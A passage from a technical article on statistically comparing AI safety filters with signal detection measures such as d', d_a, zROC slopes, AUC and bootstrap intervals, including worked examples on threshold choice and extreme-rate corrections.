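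Separate values also help an operator choose a remedy. The filter in *Reflex-Guard* missed every prompt in one attack family at its default threshold of 0.25. With the threshold lowered to 0.03, it caught all of them and reportedly flagged none of 2,000 safe prompts. If these results are right, the filter separated this family from safe prompts perfectly and only the threshold was wrong, whereas the dedicated detectors in Biswas's tests would need retraining to recognise hidden instructions. But the absence of false alarms is hard to believe, because the same classifier's published precision at the default threshold implies that about 5% of safe prompts score above 0.25, and lowering the threshold can only increase the number flagged.

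The lowest hit rate among the tested attack families is an upper limit on the filter's worst-case hit rate, apart from sampling error, because an attacker can always use a known attack. Testing more families can lower this limit but never raise it. The worst case may be lower than the limit, because testing by family can't reveal families that nobody has thought of.

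## How to test whether a d' comparison is valid

Two copies of one filter with different thresholds detect harm equally well, so a sound test of detection ability should find no difference between them, but a test based on d' often does. Suppose the filter's zROC is a straight line with a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of 2. One copy runs at a false-alarm rate of 10% and the other at 1%, each on a separate set of 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful items. Their true d' values are 2.26 and 2.47, and a standard significance test will find a significant difference about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With 10,000 items of each kind, it will do so more than 99% of the time.

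### How often the wrong index finds a false difference

Rotello, Masson and Verde (2008), in *Type I error rates and power analyses for single-point sensitivity measures*, simulated participants who had the same ability in two conditions but different criteria. When the index did not match the model that generated the data, the rate of falsely detecting a difference in ability was typically above 20%, according to a summary by Rhodes, Cowan and colleagues (2018) in *Interaction effects on common measures of sensitivity*.

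Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein repeated and extended these simulations in *Stop using d′ and start using da*. When the variances were equal, d' produced a false difference in the intended 5% of experiments. With a slope of 0.8, 100 simulated people and 256 trials per condition, it did so in 98% to 100% of experiments.

Levi and colleagues then gave 960 people two memory tests each, telling them that about 30% of the words in one test and 70% in the other would be old. In fact, half the words in each test were old. Participants answered "old" 41% of the time when told to expect 30% and 60% of the time when told to expect 70%, but the average ROC curves of the two tests overlapped. The researchers repeatedly divided the participants at random into mock experiments and counted how many showed a significant difference in ability.

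| People per experiment | d' | A' | H − F | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12.8% | 12.1% | 14.3% | 4.7% |
| 48 | 23.7% | 21.9% | 27.0% | 6.1% |
| 96 | 45.4% | 42.1% | 51.8% | 8.9% |
| 192 | 79.0% | 75.7% | 85.5% | 14.6% |

The error rate of d_a also rises with sample size. Levi and colleagues attribute this to imprecise slope estimates, since they had at most five points per curve. But all the mock experiments drew on the same 960 people, so a slight real difference between the two tests would produce the same pattern.

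Mistakes of this kind can affect public policy. Levi and colleagues cite research on police lineups that seemed to show that witnesses identify culprits better when they see suspects one at a time. The researchers measured accuracy by the ratio of correct to false identifications, which rises when witnesses become less willing to choose anyone. For the better filter in the accuracy table near the start, the equivalent ratio, H/F, rises from 4.9 at the low threshold to 73 at the high one. A buyer who ranks filters by precision at their default thresholds risks the same mistake.

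### A procedure for two filters with scores

A tester who has two filters and a set of labelled items can check a comparison in six steps.

1. Score every item with both filters, and keep the unrounded scores.
2. Move a threshold through each filter's scores and plot z(H) against z(F) for both filters on the same axes. Mark the false-alarm rate at which the operator intends to run the filter.
3. Check whether each curve is straight, what its slope is and whether the curves cross, above all near the mark.
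4. Fit the binormal model to each filter by maximum likelihood, and compare the fitted hit rate at the intended false-alarm rate with the observed one.
5. Calculate the differences between the filters in d_a, AUC and hit rate at the intended false-alarm rate, each with a paired bootstrap interval.
6. Repeat the analysis for each attack family and each kind of safe traffic.

Scoring the same items with both filters makes the comparison more precise, because an unusually hard sample lowers both filters' scores. Filters A and B from the discussion of unequal variance catch 75% and 86% of harmful items at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With separate test sets, each of 10,000 safe and 1,000 harmful items, the 95% interval for B's lead would run from about 7 to 15 percentage points. If both filters score the same items and the errors in their hit rates have a correlation of 0.6, the interval narrows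 to between 8 and 14 points, as much as it would if the test set were doubled. The analysis has to account for the pairing, because treating the results as separate samples inflates the variance, according to NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*.

#### Reading the plot

A small test may not be enough to distinguish a slope of 0.8 from a slope of 1. For filter A, whose true slope is 1, the estimated slope between false-alarm rates of 10% and 1% has a 95% margin of error of about 0.25 with 1,000 items of each kind, and 0.08 with 10,000. The curve also becomes unreliable at its strict end, so it helps to draw it dotted where fewer than ten false alarms remain.

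Measuring the slope over successive stretches reveals a bend. For the earlier test set in which 20% of harmful items were subtle, the slope rises from 0.25 to 0.68 as the threshold becomes stricter. A gap between neighbouring points usually means many items have the same score.

#### Fitting the binormal model

To fit the model without assuming that the reported scores are normal, the tester ranks the items by score and divides the ranking into categories, with boundaries t₁, t₂ and so on. Under the model, a safe item falls between two neighbouring boundaries t and u with probability Φ(u) − Φ(t), and a harmful item does so with probability Φ((u − m)/σ) − Φ((t − m)/σ). A computer then searches for the values of m, σ and the boundaries that make the observed counts most probable. The fitted slope is 1/σ. *The Use of the 'Binormal' Model for Parametric ROC Analysis* (Hanley, 1996) describes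 LABROC, a program by Metz that does this for laboratory tests. The method gives the same result for logits and probabilities because it uses only the order of the scores.

Ordinary regression is a poor way to fit a line to the zROC points. Neighbouring points share most of their items, so their errors are correlated, and both z(H) and z(F) contain sampling error.

Hanley argues that the size of the departure from the binormal model matters, and that a significance test cannot settle whether the model is good enough. A tester can therefore set a tolerance in advance, such as three percentage points between the fitted and observed hit rates at the intended false-alarm rate. Hanley found that rescaling brought many oddly shaped pairs of distributions close to binormal, but judged this by eye, and the pairs shown had AUCs of only 0.6 and 0.8. The finding is therefore weak evidence that the model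 fits a filter with an AUC of 0.98 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

#### Bootstrapping the difference

The bootstrap estimates sampling error by drawing new test sets from the existing one. The tester draws safe and harmful items separately, at random and with replacement, until each new set is as large as the original. Each item keeps its scores from both filters. For each new set, the tester finds the thresholds again and recalculates every difference. After a few thousand test sets, the middle 95% of the values for each difference form its interval.

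If 50 prompts are rewrites of one attack, the bootstrap should resample them as a group, because treating them as independent would make the confidence interval too narrow. The bootstrap also can't produce a score for a safe prompt above the highest one in the test, so its intervals are unreliable at thresholds where only a few false alarms remain.

These intervals apply to two finished filters. Simulations in *Analysis of Competing Classifiers using Components of Variance of ROC Accuracy Measures* (Maloof, Beiden and Wagner, 2002) support the theory that most of the variance in a single classifier's measured performance comes from the limited test sample. To support the broader claim that one training method is better than another, a developer would have to train several filters with each method.

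#### Comparing attack families

Testing many families at the 5% level produces a false difference in about one in 20 of those with no real difference. The choice of index can also change the conclusion about where an update helped most. Rhodes and colleagues show that an unsuitable index can create or hide a difference in improvement, even when the criterion never changes.

For example, suppose an update raises the hit rate from 50% to 69% on one attack family and from 90% to 96% on another, while the false-alarm rate stays the same. The first family gains more percentage points (19 versus 6), the second loses a larger share of its misses (60% versus 38%), and d' rises by about 0.5 for both. Publishing the hit rates before and after the update lets readers choose the comparison that matters to them.

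### Which index the result supports

| What the test shows | What the tester can report |
|---|---|
| Both curves are straight, with slopes close to 1 | d', which also predicts hit rates at other false-alarm rates in the tested range |
| Both curves are straight and have the same slope, but it is not 1 | d_a, which ranks the filters correctly at every threshold |
| The slopes differ or the curves bend, but one filter is ahead at every false-alarm rate measured | AUC for the ranking, and hit rates for the size of the lead |
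| The curves cross | Hit rates at the intended false-alarm rate |
| Tied scores leave a gap at the intended false-alarm rate | Hit rates at the nearest false-alarm rates that both filters can reach |
| Different filters win on different attack families or kinds of safe traffic | A separate result for each, with no overall index |

The farther apart the operating points are, the closer to 1 the slope must be. The error in a d' comparison is the slope's distance from 1 multiplied by the difference between the two z(F) values. For false-alarm rates of 10% and 1%, that difference is 1.04, so if both filters have a slope of 0.9, the comparison shifts by about 0.1. An error of that size could reverse a lead of 0.05 in d', but not a lead of 0.5.

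When two filters have the same false-alarm rate, d' ranks them correctly at that operating point, whatever the shape of their ROC curves. The equal-variance assumption matters only if the tester wants to predict their performance at another threshold.

### When a vendor provides only verdicts

Some commercial filters return "safe" or "unsafe" with no score. The tester then has only one operating point for each filter, which isn't enough to determine the slope. The tester can still calculate d_a for a range of plausible slopes and report whether the ranking changes. The harm detectors discussed earlier had implied slopes between 0.79 and 1.35, so 0.6 to 1.5 is a reasonable range to try.

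The table does this for three of the models in Hu's comparison, treating each model's average rates as a single operating point.

| Assumed slope | gpt-5.4-mini | Gemma-2-9B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.99 | 2.19 | 1.70 |
| 0.8 | 2.10 | 2.13 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 2.05 | 1.79 |
| 1.25 | 2.20 | 1.94 | 1.79 |
| 1.5 | 2.21 | 1.84 | 1.78 |

The order of gpt-5.4-mini and Gemma depends on the slope. They tie at 0.83, the slope of the line through their two operating points in z units, and Gemma leads at lower slopes. A tester should report the comparison as undecided, even though d' puts gpt-5.4-mini ahead.

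The other two rankings depend less on the slope. R1-Distill has fewer hits and more false alarms than gpt-5.4-mini, so it ranks lower at any shared slope. It would rank above Gemma only at a shared slope above 1.7.

All of this assumes that the filters have the same slope, which we cannot confirm from verdicts. If each slope can be between 0.6 and 1.5, the predicted hit rate at a false-alarm rate of 1% is between 25% and 60% for gpt-5.4-mini and between 13% and 66% for Gemma. Either filter could have a much higher hit rate than the other, so we cannot usefully rank them at that false-alarm rate from these verdicts.

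More operating points would help, and some products provide them through a strictness setting or severity labels. Each setting or boundary between labels adds a point to the curve. Two points give a slope, but checking whether the curve is straight requires at least three.

### Rates of 0 and 1

The usual remedy for an infinite d' is the log-linear correction, which adds half an item to each of the four counts, whether or not either rate is extreme. A common alternative changes a rate of 0 to 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 to 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items used to calculate the rate, and leaves other rates unchanged.

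*Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compared the two rules in simulated experiments. The average d' from the log-linear rule was always too low, while the average from the other rule could be too high or too low and was usually further off. With a true d' of 3, a false-alarm rate of 5% and 100 trials, the log-linear rule averaged 2.98 and the other rule averaged 3.12.

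The log-linear correction also limits d' to a maximum that depends on the size of the test. A filter with no errors gets about 5.2 on 100 safe and 100 harmful items, 6.6 on 1,000 of each and 7.8 on 10,000 of each. A filter with one miss and one false alarm on the 1,000-of-each test gets 5.9, so it appears better than a filter with no errors on the 100-of-each test. If two filters were tested on different numbers of items, the tester can first draw random subsets of the larger test that match the size of the smaller one.

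This bias affects strict filters even when they make errors. A filter with a true d' of 3 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% has an average corrected d' of about 2.45 with 100 items of each kind and 2.94 with 1,000. Better filters are also harder to rank because their d' estimates are less precise. With 1,000 items of each kind and a neutral criterion, the standard error is 0.07 for a d' of 2 and 0.12 for a d' of 4.

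Larger tests reduce both errors, but they don't correct the error from assuming the wrong slope. If a filter has a slope of 0.6 and a d_a of 2, its one-point d' at a false-alarm rate of 1% approaches 2.58 as the test grows.

A tester who has the filter's scores can often avoid the correction. Hautus suggests merging neighbouring rating categories until no rate is 0 or 1, and the maximum-likelihood fit can use empty categories. If the tester has only verdicts, confidence limits are more informative than a corrected d'. For a filter that makes no errors on 100 safe and 100 harmful items, the one-sided 95% limits are a false-alarm rate of at most 3% and a hit rate of at least 97%. Under the equal-variance model, these limits correspond to a d' of about 3.8, and the test sets no upper limit on d'.
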